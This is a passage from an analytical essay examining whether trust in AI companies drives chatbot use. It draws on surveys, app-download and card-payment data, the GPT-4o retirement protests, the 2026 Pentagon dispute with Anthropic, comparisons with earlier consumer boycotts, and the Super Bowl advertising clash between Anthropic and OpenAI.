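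Weakly held opinions are a more promising explanation. In an April 2025 survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025), 54% of Americans did not know enough to say whether the people leading AI development represent their interests, while 37% thought they do not and 5% thought they do. Caliber similarly found that 45% neither agreed nor disagreed that AI content is accurate. People with no opinion of a company's character have no reason to avoid its chatbot on those grounds, and people who say they trust the company "not much" after a moment's thought may have only a slight reason.

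### Bad news in late 2025

It is also possible that use does build trust, and that trust would have kept rising if the news had been better. The unfavorable headlines that Laughlin lists for late 2025 fit this explanation. If so, trust should have risen wherever use grew without such news. Over the year to April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT rose in 12 of the 15 countries for which Laughlin gives the change and fell in the United States (−1.4), Canada (−3.1) and Australia (−6.5). Net trust in Gemini rose in all 15.

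However, trust in ChatGPT rose by 4.6 points in Britain, where people read many of the same headlines. Lee also found that trust fell among ChatGPT's users in the last two surveys of 2025 but not among non-users, although the news reached both groups. Users may have had bad experiences, or the newest users may have been less enthusiastic than the early ones and lowered the average. Non-users also had less trust to lose. *The next media fueled moral technology panic*, which linked repeated surveys to the content of the news, found that exposure to news did not influence people's views of ChatGPT's effect on society. Headlines may still have affected trust in the brand, which is a different measure, but the evidence that they did is mostly based on timing.

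### Gemini's gain

Google's Gemini is the only large AI brand in which trust clearly grew in the United States over the year. Trust in Gemini rose six points, while trust in seven of the ten leading brands fell. One possible cause is that Google includes Gemini in its own popular products, but several competitors do the same with their assistants.

| Brand | Change in US net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 | Owner's existing products that carry it |
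|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +6.0 | Google Search, Android |
| Anthropic | +1.4 | None |
| Apple Intelligence | +1.2 | iPhone |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.6 | Windows, Office |
| DeepSeek | −1.5 | None |
| OpenAI | −2.2 | None |
| Character.AI | −2.5 | None |
| Meta AI | −5.0 | Facebook, WhatsApp |
| Perplexity | −5.4 | None |
| xAI | −5.5 | X |

The five brands with such products lost 0.8 points on average, and the other five lost 2.0. That 1.2-point gap is small compared with the 11-point gap between Gemini and Meta AI, so distribution alone can't account for Gemini's gain.

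There is also little sign that Gemini's users found it better than its rivals. In Awan and colleagues' late 2025 survey, Gemini was the second most used assistant, but its users rated their satisfaction at 3.51 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for ChatGPT and 3.80 for Claude. More Gemini users were dissatisfied than "extremely satisfied". Most respondents were technology enthusiasts, and Gemini could have improved afterward, so the general public's experience may have been better.

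Google's standing is a more likely cause, but a long-established reputation can't explain a change within one year unless something else changed too. More people may have formed an opinion of Gemini. Its net trust is +43 among people with an opinion of it, so if newcomers split the same way, 14% of adults forming an opinion would account for its six-point gain without anyone changing their mind. This is plausible because, as Laughlin notes, the share of people with a view of Gemini had only recently passed half.

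Microsoft's Copilot complicates that explanation. Like Gemini, it has a familiar parent company and comes with widely used software, and people with an opinion of it view it almost as favorably, yet its net trust did not grow. A trusted owner and wide distribution may be necessary for a gain like Gemini's, but they were evidently not enough for Copilot.

### Japan

In Japan, Laughlin reports, trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose closely in step with use, and Gemini caught up with ChatGPT. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the two each gained more than 15 percentage points in users, more than any other brand Morning Consult tracks there. OpenAI and Copilot were also among the six fastest-growing brands.

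Google Search is the most trusted brand in Japan, and the Google brand ranks third, ahead of Toyota and Panasonic. Laughlin considers this an advantage for Gemini. That advantage may explain how Gemini caught up in trust, but it can't explain the growth in use, because ChatGPT gained just as many users without the backing of a household name in Japan. Japanese adults also trust ChatGPT only slightly more than Americans do, so rapid adoption did not depend on a high level of trust.

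Some of the reported growth may not be real. The food company Meiji gained 9.3 points in users over the same year, and the drinks company Suntory gained 8.0. Long-established brands rarely grow that fast, and a change in the survey's sample could have raised the figures for many brands. Correcting for such a change would shrink the AI brands' larger gains but probably not erase them. Both measures rose that year, but this does not show which one influenced the other.

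### Which comes first

Experience with a chatbot seems to improve opinions of its ability. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports a study in which participants used personalized chatbots over repeated sessions. In every version of the study, they found the chatbot increasingly competent and useful and felt closer to it. Longer use can reverse the effect. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes code. After first using it, 49% trusted it more and 17% trusted it less, but decreases in trust became more common after extended use, perhaps because students had seen more of its mistakes.

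Trust may affect use mainly by shaping people's judgments about the product. In *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026), trust had no significant direct relationship with students' intention to use a chatbot. More trusting students found chatbots more useful and easier to use, and those beliefs were associated with a stronger intention to use them.

A third possibility is that something else causes both trust and use. *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 11,259 people who had used AI, those with positive attitudes to it consistently trusted both the technology and the major technology companies more. *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times and found that those with consistently higher political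 trust, especially in the European Union, had more positive attitudes toward AI. A trusting disposition could lead someone both to think well of OpenAI and to try ChatGPT, without either causing the other.

Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can remove such lasting differences. Researchers subtract each person's own average from each of their answers, leaving only the ups and downs. If *u* is a person's use and *r* their trust, both measured from that average, the researchers estimate

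*u*(next survey) = *a* × *u*(now) + *b* × *r*(now)

*r*(next survey) = *c* × *r*(now) + *d* × *u*(now).

A positive *b* means people use AI more after their trust has risen above its usual level, and a positive *d* means they trust it more after a period of heavier use. Both can be positive. The method still can't rule out a temporary outside cause, such as a much better model that raises trust first and then use.

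In *Tool or Social Actor?*, Klein and Utz showed how much it can matter to separate differences between people from changes within one person. They surveyed active AI users four times, starting with 617 people and ending with 485. Within each survey, people who saw AI as a social actor differed from those who saw it as a tool in how intelligent and enjoyable they found it, and this helped explain how credible they thought it was. The researchers did not find that chain of effects within the same person over time. Most of the evidence on trust and use comes from surveys of different people at a single moment, which could be misleading in the same way.

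The most relevant panel study comes from the same German research institute. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes a panel of Americans surveyed six times between late 2024 and mid-2025 to test whether changes in trust predict which tasks people later hand over to AI. The sample fell from 1,007 to 434, so those who remained may have been unusually interested in AI. WRKdefined's *Navigating the evolving landscape of human reliance on generative AI* summarizes what appears to be the same study. Over ten months, participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI or share information with it, especially for personally meaningful activities, while delegation of professional writing held fairly steady.

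National trust in AI brands and use of AI were both rising for much of that period. The results may differ because newcomers were raising the national figures while experienced users were becoming more selective. If so, distrust shows more in what users refuse to hand over than in how many users there are. But the panels measured attitudes to AI or to a favorite assistant, not whether losing faith in a company makes people leave it.

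### What users say made them choose

When asked, users say they chose their assistant for the product itself. Awan and colleagues collected their ratings mainly from 237 respondents to the second round of their survey. About 80% of those who gave details used AI daily, and 28% were software developers, so these respondents know far more about chatbots than the average user.

Users rated nine possible reasons for choosing an assistant from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's 139 raters gave the most weight to its interface (4.06), followed by speed (3.86). Claude's 45 raters gave the most weight to its suitability for work (3.84) and the quality of its answers (3.80), and DeepSeek's 41 to recommendations from others (4.02). Content policy was the main reason only for Grok (3.69, from 26 raters). It was the reason closest to a judgment of a company's values, but these users seemed to want a chatbot that refuses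 less.

The list left out the company's conduct, so reputation could appear only indirectly. A friend who recommends Claude may do so because of Anthropic's principles or because it writes good code, and the survey can't separate the two. Answers in people's own words don't settle the matter either, because respondents were asked for the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models, which invites complaints about products. Among 170 complaints, the most common were about false answers (38) and refusals or filtered content (26), and none of the ten leading themes concerned a company's behavior.

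### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most users. Users who were angry with the company but attached to the model protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts in the first nine days of the protest over GPT-4o. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Demands for user rights appeared in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of the others. Few posts described moving to a rival. Lai's explanation is that the protesters felt their companion existed only inside ChatGPT, so leaving would not bring it back.

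In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) extended the analysis to 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, using an OpenAI model to classify them. The largest theme was OpenAI's response and whether people could trust the company, which was the main subject of 15% of the posts clear enough to classify. Only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% cited the lack of an equivalent. Many protesters therefore distrusted OpenAI but still wanted its product, much as the usefulness view predicts.

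These posts are poor evidence of how many people left. Someone who had happily moved to Gemini or Claude had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o, and 6,270 accounts are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Neither study recorded cancellations. Wu cites some evidence of the model's commercial value when it was new: the analytics firm Appfigures estimated that ChatGPT's mobile app revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024.

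OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and the protest peaked. This was five days after the Super Bowl and about two weeks before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon came to a head. Anyone who canceled ChatGPT that month because they missed the old model would be counted in the same figures as people who joined the boycott over OpenAI's conduct.

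## The Pentagon dispute of 2026 as a test

On February 27, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the US government cut ties with Anthropic because it refused to lift two limits on the military use of Claude. OpenAI announced its own military contract within hours. That weekend, many Americans deleted ChatGPT and downloaded Claude.

All three views of reputation are consistent with a burst like this, but they differ on whether it should last. On the goodness view, Claude should keep its gains for as long as people think well of Anthropic; on the costly-signal view, until Anthropic backs down; and on the usefulness view, only if the new users find Claude better than what they used before.

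### The refusal and the contract

The dispute began after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in early January, when Anthropic asked Palantir, its defense partner, whether the military had used Claude in the operation. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the inquiry routine, but that Emil Michael, a senior official at the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), took it as a warning. He feared that a safeguard might make Claude refuse a request during the next fight, and that the military had no other supplier. The Pentagon later insisted that AI companies make their models available for "all lawful purposes".

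*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), dated February 26, defended the two exceptions Anthropic wanted, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not kept up with AI, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He did not reject fully autonomous weapons in principle, but said that current AI was too unreliable to power them. According to Amodei, the Pentagon had threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a "supply chain risk" and use a wartime production law to force it to remove the safeguards.

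*The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Pentagon called its terms "best and final" and that its attacks became personal. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the military and some others to phase it out, according to Fortune (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes outside experts who thought the Pentagon should simply have canceled the contract. It also reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had opened his own talks with the Pentagon a day after Hegseth met Amodei, and had advised it against using the label.

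OpenAI maintained that it had given up nothing. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed the same two limits as Anthropic and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI argued that it could enforce them better because its models would run only in the cloud, under its own safety systems and with its staff involved. The contract language it published was looser than this summary. It allowed all lawful uses, barred the AI from directing weapons only where law or department policy already required human control, and ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. These limits rested largely on existing law, which Amodei considered inadequate for limiting surveillance.

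On March 2 OpenAI announced new wording that prohibited deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired data, the example Amodei had used four days earlier. OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on the change after a widespread backlash but had not formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) appeared the next day. Altman admitted that the rushed deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

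Anthropic also drew criticism. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* quotes Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who runs a robotics center at George Mason University. She blamed Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the "mess", saying the company had led the way in exaggerating what AI systems could do. Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4 and said it would sue. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said that the label covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post. A federal judge temporarily blocked the designation later that month.

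### The first four days

The most widely repeated figure from that weekend comes from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday, February 28, compared with an average day-to-day change of 9% over the previous 30 days. This means that about four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday, not that people were deleting it at 33 times the usual rate.

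Daily uninstall counts fluctuate, so the average of their daily changes can be positive even when the level isn't rising. A count that goes from 100 to 150 and back to 100 has changed by +50% and then −33%, which averages about +8%. The 9% therefore doesn't mean that uninstalls had been growing steadily, since growth of 9% a day would multiply them by 13 in a month.

From Saturday to Tuesday, uninstalls averaged three times their daily rate over the previous 30 days. In those four days, the backlash added about eight days' worth of normal uninstalls, or roughly 2% of a normal year's total. Uninstalls were still rising on Tuesday, so the final total was higher. Some people who uninstalled may have kept using ChatGPT in a browser or reinstalled the app later.

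Claude's gain is easier to establish than ChatGPT's loss because two competing analytics firms agree on it. The table compares Sensor Tower's figures for US downloads with Similarweb's, which appeared in Digiday's *In graphic detail*.

| Change in downloads from the previous day | Fri., Feb. 27 | Sat., Feb. 28 | Sun., March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Sensor Tower | +37% | +51% | not given |
| Claude, Similarweb | not given | not given | +69% |
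| ChatGPT, Sensor Tower | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT, Similarweb | not given | not given | +4% |

Sensor Tower estimates that Claude's downloads doubled in two days. It estimates that ChatGPT's downloads fell after the contract, but they had jumped on Friday, so by Sunday they were only about 6% below Thursday's level. Similarweb estimates that they rose on Sunday. Changes this small may be beyond what either firm's methods can detect, so it is uncertain whether the contract put off any new ChatGPT users that weekend.

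Claude reached first place among free iPhone apps in the United States on Saturday. Similarweb estimated that Claude had 185,510 downloads on Sunday, compared with 312,210 for ChatGPT. The ranking and the estimates can both be right because Apple's chart omits Android phones. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude was still fifth on the Google Play store on Monday, while ChatGPT was second. According to Sensor Tower, Claude passed ChatGPT in total US downloads for the first time that day.

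ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell by 13% that Saturday and 5% that Sunday, but people probably use chatbots less when they are not at work or school. Sensor Tower puts the fall from the previous week at only 2%. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose by 3% on Monday. Its mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so if 1% of its users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%.

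Only a small share of ChatGPT's users left angry reviews in the app store. One-star reviews rose from the day before by 775% on Saturday, 100% on Sunday and 480% on Monday, when they passed 5,000. Based on those increases, there were about 50 on Friday. Five thousand is a lot for one day, but it is small compared with ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users.

### The size of the boycott

The QuitGPT campaign started in January, before the Pentagon contract. The figure of 2.5 million signatures comes from its organizers, and signing does not commit anyone to leaving ChatGPT. The signers also had mixed motives. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that some people who wanted to drop ChatGPT cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Trump.

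The signatures amount to less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's users, and ChatGPT was already losing market share much faster than that. Alberto Romero reports that its share of the US market for chatbot apps fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, an average of about two percentage points a month. If 0.3% of ChatGPT's users had left for other chatbots, its share would have dropped by little more than a tenth of a point, or about two days of that decline. If Americans make up a sixth of ChatGPT's users, and every signer was American and quit, the US loss would still equal only about 12 days of the decline.

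ChatGPT's use grew even as its share fell. TV Technology's *Comscore’s New AI Intelligence Report Shows Massive Growth for Claude* (2026) reports that the measurement company Comscore counted 244 million desktop conversations with ChatGPT in March 2026, up 55% in a year. Claude had 22 million, nearly 20 times as many as in October 2025. The dispute can explain only some of Claude's growth, since four of those five months came before it.

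Claude's user retention was also improving before the dispute. Digiday cites estimates by the analytics firm Apptopia that Claude's churn, the rate at which users leave, fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February 2026. Almost all of that improvement must have come before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

### Praise for Anthropic and anger at OpenAI

Because the refusal and the contract came a day apart, it is hard to tell whether people were rewarding Anthropic or punishing OpenAI. Online sentiment scores help separate these explanations. Pulsar, a social media analytics company, scored how positive the conversation about each company was between February 20 and March 4, on a scale from 0 to 100.

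| | Before the contract | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 61.2 | 63.9 | +2.7 |
| OpenAI | 55.5 | 49.3 | −6.2 |
| Gap | 5.7 | 14.6 | +8.9 |

OpenAI's fall accounts for 70% of the increase in the gap between its score and Anthropic's. This fits the costly-signal view's prediction that bad conduct affects a reputation more than good conduct does, although Anthropic also had less room to rise because it started from a higher score. The gap alone is a poor measure of Anthropic's success, since most of the increase would have occurred even if nobody's opinion of Anthropic had changed.

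The scores describe people who post about AI companies, a small and unusual part of the public. Their mood also depends heavily on the products. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracked Reddit discussions of chatbots around the release of new models. After Anthropic released Claude 4.1 in 2025, complaints that its performance had declined rose by 6.8 percentage points as a share of the discussion, and 80% of those posts were negative. Anthropic had acknowledged a four-day fault and announced stricter usage limits. In late February 2026, OpenAI was still facing protests over GPT-4o, and these may have lowered its score before the contract.

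### Subscriptions in the spring

Card payments are a better guide than downloads to whether Claude's gains lasted. The data firm Indagari analyzed billions of anonymized card transactions from about 28 million US consumers for TechCrunch (March 28, available at BusinessGhana). Claude gained new subscribers in record numbers between January and February, and a record number of former subscribers returned in February. Most new subscribers chose the cheapest plan, at $20 a month.

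The timing leaves it unclear whether the refusal caused the growth in Claude subscriptions. Growth was especially steep between late January, when newspapers began to report on the feud, and February 26, when Amodei published his refusal. Many people therefore subscribed before the events that put Claude at the top of the App Store. Reports of the feud may have attracted some of them, but Anthropic also ran Super Bowl commercials and released new products in those weeks. ChatGPT kept gaining paying subscribers rapidly after its uninstalls spiked, perhaps because most people who deleted the app had been using it for free.

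By mid-May, Claude's paying customers and revenue from them had grown roughly 75% since January, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Anthropic had told TechCrunch in March that its paid subscriptions had already more than doubled that year. Anthropic's count may include foreign customers and people who pay through Apple, whom American card data would miss.

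The total kept growing after sign-ups spiked in March, but that doesn't show that the people who joined then stayed, because others could have replaced them. Someone who took out a monthly plan on February 28 and kept it had renewed twice by mid-May. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT still kept a larger share of its new sign-ups than Claude did, though the difference was shrinking. A firm answer would require following the March subscribers as a group, and neither company has published such figures.

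The Next Web also suggested that Claude's standing with consumers had benefited from a second clash with Washington in June, when the government ordered Anthropic to shut down its two most powerful models. But Indagari's data stop in mid-May, so they can't show any effect of the order.

### What users said they preferred

YouGov began tracking AI brands daily in mid-January, so its data cover the dispute and the months after it. It asks US adults who have used generative AI in the past 30 days which tools they would consider, and then which of those they like or prefer using most. YouGov (2026) compared the averages for February and July.

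| Brand | Preference, February to July average | Change, February to July |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.7% | −5.9 points |
| Gemini | 18.2% | +6.8 |
| Copilot | 8.2% | +3.0 |
| Claude | 6.1% | +0.8 |

ChatGPT lost ground, as expected if the contract did lasting damage. But Google, which had no part in the dispute, gained the most, and Claude gained less than Copilot. Supporters of the goodness view could argue that people put off by OpenAI chose the alternative they knew best, which may be true of some. Only 59% of these AI users had heard of Claude, compared with 94% for ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's share of app use had been falling and Gemini's rising for at least a year, so that trend can explain most of the change. YouGov noted that Gemini's rise came as Google was promoting new AI models and products.

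The comparison may understate what Claude gained. The February average includes three weeks after the Super Bowl and the first two days after Amodei's refusal, so it contains some of the rise. The comparison also leaves out the months in between and would not show a jump in March that faded by July. YouGov has only two weeks of data from before February, so there is no long earlier trend to compare either change with.

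Search Engine Journal's *AI Brand Preference Now Splits By Generation* reports that consideration of Claude among Generation Z rose from 14.2% to 28.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Consideration of OpenAI in the same age group also about doubled, although OpenAI had signed the contract that the boycotters objected to. The increase for Claude is therefore weak evidence that a generation that distrusts AI companies rewarded the refusal. Something that helped both companies, such as young people's growing use of AI at work and in their studies, explains the increases better than their opposite decisions about the Pentagon.

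Consideration is also a loose measure, since a person can be open to several brands at once. When YouGov asked people which one tool they liked most, 10.6% of Generation Z's AI users chose Claude and 44.4% chose ChatGPT. Claude was more popular with knowledge workers (7.1%) than with frontline and operational workers such as drivers and cooks (1.9%). Different moral views might explain some of that gap, but a product that is good at writing and code would also be more popular with knowledge workers.

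### Business customers

The government had declared Anthropic a security risk, which gave businesses a reason to avoid it. Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, publishes the share of its US business customers that pay each AI developer. By this measure, Anthropic grew fastest just as the government was trying to isolate it.

| Month | Anthropic | Change from the previous month | OpenAI |
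|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | +2.1 points | 35.8% |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | not given | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | +2.8 | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | +4.9 | about 35% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | +6.2 | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | +3.8 | 32.3% |
| May 2026 (new method) | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% |
| October 2026 (new method) | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% |

Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* concluded that businesses "shrugged" off the designation. If Amodei was right that it applied only to work done directly under Pentagon contracts, most of them faced little risk. Ramp's customers also include many technology companies backed by venture capital, which may be less nervous than a typical firm.

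Business adoption of Anthropic's products began accelerating before the refusal. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* described the October gain as Anthropic's second largest on record, and Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, which covered January, appeared more than two weeks before the contract fell through. February's gain was a record, but the refusal came only two days before the month ended.

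By a rough calculation, the dispute could have added anywhere from almost nothing to 4.4 points to Anthropic's April figure, depending on which earlier month represents normal growth. If Anthropic had kept gaining 4.9 points a month, as it did in February, it would have reached 29.3% in March and 34.2% in April. The actual figures were 30.6% and 34.4%, so the dispute would have added about one point in March and almost nothing by April. If Anthropic had instead returned to January's pace of 2.8 points a month, it would have reached only 30.0% in April, 4.4 points below the actual figure. Neither month is a very good baseline. February included the Super Bowl and weeks of headlines about the feud, while January may have been too early to reflect the full effect of new products.

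OpenAI's losses among businesses were also smaller than they first appeared. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), the source of the figures in the table, reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time in April. Ramp then changed its method to capture more spending by large firms. In Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, Anthropic gained 2.5 points in May and OpenAI lost 0.1. Subtracting those changes puts OpenAI about a point ahead in April under the new method, so the month in which Anthropic took the lead depends on the method. OpenAI was regaining ground by August (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*), and in October its share was a point higher than in May.

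Many businesses were adding a supplier instead of replacing one. Ramp found that about 16% of businesses paid both Anthropic and OpenAI in January, so roughly four in five of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. These firms can reward Anthropic without punishing OpenAI, and their reasons for adding a supplier seem practical. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* warned that high costs, outages and worsening service could end Anthropic's lead.

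More recent figures suggest that businesses care little about the politics of their suppliers. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI is the fastest-growing software vendor in Ramp's data, and 6.3% of businesses paid it in October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, attributes this growth to its coding product and a popular agent, and sees no evidence that Musk's relationship with the Trump administration will slow adoption. If businesses do care little about such things, it is doubtful that Amodei's principles attracted many of them.

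### Rival explanations for Claude's rise

Claude was already climbing Apple's US chart when the dispute peaked. It ranked 124th on January 28, according to Sensor Tower, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it was 42nd before the Super Bowl commercials and in the top ten afterward. Semafor's *Downloads of Anthropic’s Claude surge after Pentagon spat* (2026) cites Anthropic as saying that daily sign-ups had tripled since November. Claude therefore rose from the top ten to first place over the weekend of the dispute, an easier step than the climb from 124th.

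Anthropic released new products throughout this period. In January it launched Claude Cowork, a tool for office tasks, and TechCrunch named Cowork and the programming tool Claude Code as drivers of subscriptions. In late March it added a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, which Anthropic says caused another surge. Sensor Tower also mentions a new feature for importing memories into Claude, which makes it easier to switch from another chatbot. Some people who were already tempted to leave ChatGPT may have switched that week for this reason.

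OpenAI also had troubles unrelated to the Pentagon. It had just retired GPT-4o and had begun putting advertisements in ChatGPT, which Anthropic's commercials criticized. The United States also began strikes on Iran on February 28, the day uninstalls jumped. News of the war could have made a military contract look much worse. If so, the contract still caused the anger, but signing it in a quieter week might have led to far fewer uninstalls.

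Publicity is harder to rule out as an explanation than any of these, because the dispute itself created it. The president denounced Anthropic by name, and newspapers covered the dispute for weeks. Reaching first place in the App Store also makes an app visible to people who don't know why it ranks first. Gemini's US downloads grew by 9% a day on February 27 and 28, compared with a usual 2%, which suggests that the news made people curious about chatbots in general or led some of them to switch from ChatGPT to Gemini.

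Evidence from abroad supports the view that the dispute itself mattered. Claude also became the top free iPhone app in six other countries, including Belgium, Germany and Norway, according to a TechCrunch report that Alberto Romero quotes. Few people there would have seen an American football commercial, so the advertising can't easily explain Claude's rise. New products were available there too, but they can't explain why it rose in so many countries at once. It is reasonable to credit the dispute with much of the jump in downloads at the end of February, but much less so with the growth of the whole spring.

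No published event study appears to separate these causes. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's mission and commercial interest may be better aligned than its critics assumed. Its evidence is that Claude topped the App Store while OpenAI accepted the military contract, but an event study would still have to examine that overlap.

### How earlier boycotts faded

Researchers have used purchase records to study a few older political boycotts. Tuchman and colleagues studied Goya, the food company whose chief executive praised President Trump in 2020, and found that its sales rose 22% but the increase disappeared within three weeks. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023), they obtained the shopping records of 33,486 households that had bought a Goya product at least once in 2019 or 2020, and matched the households to the 2020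 election results in their counties. They also adjusted for seasons, holidays, prices and extra grocery shopping during the pandemic.

News coverage had suggested the opposite. More than 1,500 stories had Goya in the headline, and only 18 mentioned the campaign to buy its products in support. Yet almost 17% of the people who bought Goya in the two weeks after the remarks had never bought it before. Only 7% of American households bought Goya regularly and could stop, so the campaign had many more potential participants than the boycott. The boycott lasted longer, with a modest effect in heavily Democratic counties for up to eight weeks, according to SciTechDaily.

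Goya's supporters made up for its critics, but in the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic the gains and losses fell on different companies. A person who left ChatGPT in protest and subscribed to Claude reduced OpenAI's income and raised Anthropic's. Claude's customer base was also small, so it had far more potential customers than existing ones, and Anthropic benefited from the same numerical advantage that had helped Goya's supporters.

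Spotify, the music service, is a closer parallel to ChatGPT because people pay for it by subscription. In January 2022 the musician Neil Young withdrew his songs to protest against the podcaster Joe Rogan, whom he accused of spreading misinformation about COVID-19. Calls to delete Spotify spread on social media, and its share price fell by 12%. In *Rejoinder*, Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023), who had earlier studied Goya, used weekly card data from a panel of 1.56 million Americans to see whether subscribers left.

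They measured the trend in subscribers before the controversy and removed it, along with the usual seasonal pattern. They then checked whether the number in each of the next eight weeks differed from what the trend predicted. They found no detectable difference in any week, and the number of subscribers grew as fast as before. Angry posts died out within two weeks. The researchers suggest that automatic renewal and personal playlists make a subscriber less likely to leave. Their data did not cover people who listen for free, who could have left or listened less without appearing in the card records.

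ChatGPT's early record looks similar, with loud protest, a jump in uninstalls and continued growth in paying subscribers. But Awan and colleagues found that most active users had already tried more than one chatbot, so leaving ChatGPT may be easier than leaving Spotify.

Claude's growth outlasted the effects in these older cases. Goya's extra sales were gone after three weeks, and two studies that Liaukonytė and colleagues cite, on chief executives who supported gun control, found that the effects disappeared within eight to ten weeks. Claude's paid subscriptions were still growing about 11 weeks after the refusal. Liaukonytė and colleagues argue that people who buy to support a cause tend to do it briefly, while people who have just learned that a product exists may go on buying it for longer. By that reasoning, Claude's lasting gains weigh against the goodness view. The longer they last,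 the more likely it is that publicity introduced people to a product they found useful.

The two explanations also predict growth in opposite places. If people chose Claude because they approved of Anthropic's defiance of the Trump administration, its growth should have been strongest in Democratic areas. If the publicity just made more people aware of Claude, growth should have been strongest where the fewest people had heard of it, which probably means Republican areas. Alvarez and colleagues found in March that Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to know of Anthropic, although the dispute itself may have widened that gap. For Goya, approval and publicity could have produced the same pattern, because Republicans may have both liked the remarks and known less about the brand. For Claude, card data by county could help distinguish the two explanations.

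## Whether image campaigns change attitudes or use

Anthropic ran its first Super Bowl commercials three weeks before it got free publicity from the Pentagon dispute. All three views of reputation accept that advertising can make a product known. They disagree about whether it can also make people think well of the company, and whether that makes them more likely to use its product.

### The campaign and OpenAI's reply

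On January 16, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for users of its free plan and of Go, its cheapest paid plan. Anthropic responded on February 4. *Claude is a space to think* promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers. Anthropic argued that people tell chatbots intimate things, and that a company selling advertising gains when a conversation turns toward a purchase. For example, someone who mentions sleeping badly might need help with stress, but the company would make more money by steering them toward a product.

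The advertising agency Mother made four films for the campaign, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. In the one that ran during the first quarter of the game, a man doing pull-ups asks how to get a six-pack quickly. An actor speaking like a chatbot starts to give sensible advice, then recommends insoles that will make him taller. Another film, about a man who wants to communicate better with his mother, ran in the half hour before kickoff. *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026) gives the films' titles as "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation", and their tagline as "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

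OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied in a post the same evening. He called the films funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI had promised never to run advertisements the way they showed. He also wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", and that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than Americans used Claude at all. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said on television that the commercial was not about OpenAI, but that is hard to believe.

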